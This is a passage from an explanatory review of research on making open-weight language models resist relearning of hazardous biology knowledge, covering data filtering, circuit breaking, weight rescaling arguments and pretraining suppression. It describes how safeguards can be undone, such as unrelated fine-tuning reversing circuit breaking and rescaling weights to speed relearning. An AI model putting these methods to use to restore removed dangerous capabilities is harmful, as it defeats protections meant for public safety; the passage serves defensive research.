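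They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge used as a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general ability.

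The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on scientific papers about the filtered subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, also disturbs activations. It trains low-rank additions that turn the activations for harmful text at right angles to their original direction. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid it. That text could hardly have taught the models the missing biology, so circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

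Filtered models could still use an answer when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and abstracts in the prompt at once.

O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that stronger attempts might succeed. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They doubt that filtering works for dispositions such as toxicity, because these don't depend on a small set of documents the way facts do.

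### Why the same information can return at different speeds

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model that lacks information does not necessarily take a long time to learn it. The case for filtering seems to assume that it does. They define recovery time as the number of training updates a given procedure needs to reduce the loss on the target task to a chosen level. They then ask whether the mutual information at release can guarantee a minimum recovery time.

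A small network shows why it can't. It multiplies its input *y*, which is 1 or −1, by two weights, *a* and *b*. The task is to output *y* itself, so the network succeeds when *ab* = 1. With the squared error ½(*ab* − 1)², one gradient step of size 1 adds *b*(1 − *ab*) to *a* and *a*(1 − *ab*) to *b*.

| Weights at release | Output at release | Weights after one step | ab after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
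| a = 0, b = 1 | Always 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0.1 | Always 0 | a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | Always 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | 0 |

All three versions compute the same function, and their outputs contain no information about y. After one step, the first has learned the task and the second has barely started. The third will never learn it under this procedure. The second is slow only because the step is too small. A step of size 100 makes *a* equal to 10, so ab = 1.

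The first row is essentially the construction at the center of Rosati and colleagues' argument. Deleting the signal in the earlier network that outputs W × y has the same effect. To cover filtering, they suppose the developer uses safe data to train only a second, separate weight. Then *a* contains no information about the harmful data either, yet one training step on that data still teaches the task. The absence of information alone therefore cannot guarantee that relearning will take more than one step.

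Large models allow similar changes. In a transformer, attention depends on products of query and key vectors. If someone multiplies the query weights by a constant c greater than 1 and divides the key weights by c, the products and the model's output stay the same. But plain gradient descent then adjusts the query weights c² times more slowly, relative to their size, and the key weights c² times faster. The rescaled model has the same function and the same information but may relearn a removed capability at a different speed. A guarantee that relearning is slow therefore has to hold for the fastest-relearning version that an outsider can easily reach.

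Training order can also change how long a model takes to recover a harmful capability without changing how much information its weights hold about the harmful data. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway toward the label of the current example. One harmful example has the label 1 or −1, and three safe ones have the label 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the safe examples bring the weight to 0.0625 or −0.0625. The weight's sign reveals the harmful label in both cases, but the model has less to relearn when the harmful example comes last.

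Rosati and colleagues also tested a small version of BERT that had learned to tell two news topics apart. They trained it to scramble its activations for these topics, which lowered its accuracy to 53.4%, close to guessing. It then needed 252 updates on average to relearn the distinction. A copy of BERT that had never learned the news task needed only 75, so slow relearning is weak evidence that little knowledge remains. The comparison is imperfect because that copy was also much worse at other topics. In one run, rescaling the scrambled model cut the number of updates it needed to recover from 280 to 25.

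### A second look at *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues then applied the rescaling to O'Brien and colleagues' published models. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates, and tested them on 100 others. They also tested the filtered model rescaled to learn faster and the unfiltered model rescaled to learn more slowly. The accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

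| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% | 125 |

The sped-up filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, and the slowed unfiltered model fell behind the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

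The results don't support so strong a conclusion. By the paper's own standard, the two models should be compared at their fastest, but the paper reports no sped-up version of the unfiltered model. Slowing that model shows that its speed depends on scaling, but doesn't show that the two models would be equally fast at their best. On 100 new questions, the sped-up filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, a difference too small to settle the matter either way.

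The test also differs from the original in that it uses 293 updates on quiz questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Practice on quiz questions can teach a model how to take the quiz, and Rosati and colleagues kept the full set of questions, on which picking the longest answer is right 46% of the time. Such shortcuts, rather than knowledge of biology, could explain the filtered model's 45.3% and part of its rise to 54.0%. It would be much more informative to repeat the original 10,000-step test on rescaled models and use the screened questions.

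Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the result on *Deep Ignorance* to these runs and this number of updates. They note that the rescaling formula applies to plain gradient descent and that other training methods need their own analysis. They also say that their theorem limits what filtering and unlearning can guarantee, but that either may still be useful in practice by slowing relearning. The one-step network is also an easy case because its input already contains the answer, whereas a filtered language model has to learn facts that its prompt doesn't provide. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

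### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Besides filtering text, a developer can train a model against unwanted knowledge during its initial training. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false biology and found no clear benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

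They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of whole documents.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
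| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU made relearning only slightly harder at any model size, which fits the earlier evidence that it mostly hides knowledge. With suppression during pretraining, relearning took about 3 times as much training in the smallest model and about 20 times as much in the largest, and the models predicted general text almost as well as before. They did somewhat worse on biology, the closest subject they were meant to keep, than with filtering alone.

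The barrier to relearning is still low in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the largest model saw in pretraining. A model can also relearn to predict medical papers more easily than it can relearn medicine, since picking up the style improves its predictions. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model still scored lower than the model with ordinary filtering after far more fine-tuning, but by then it did no worse than the model with token filtering.

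Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule with which each model relearned fastest. This guards against the simplest version of the problem that Rosati and colleagues raise, in which a model looks resistant only because the training steps are too small for it. Glarou and Jaggi don't report rescaling the weights before fine-tuning, and doing so might still reduce the 20-fold difference.
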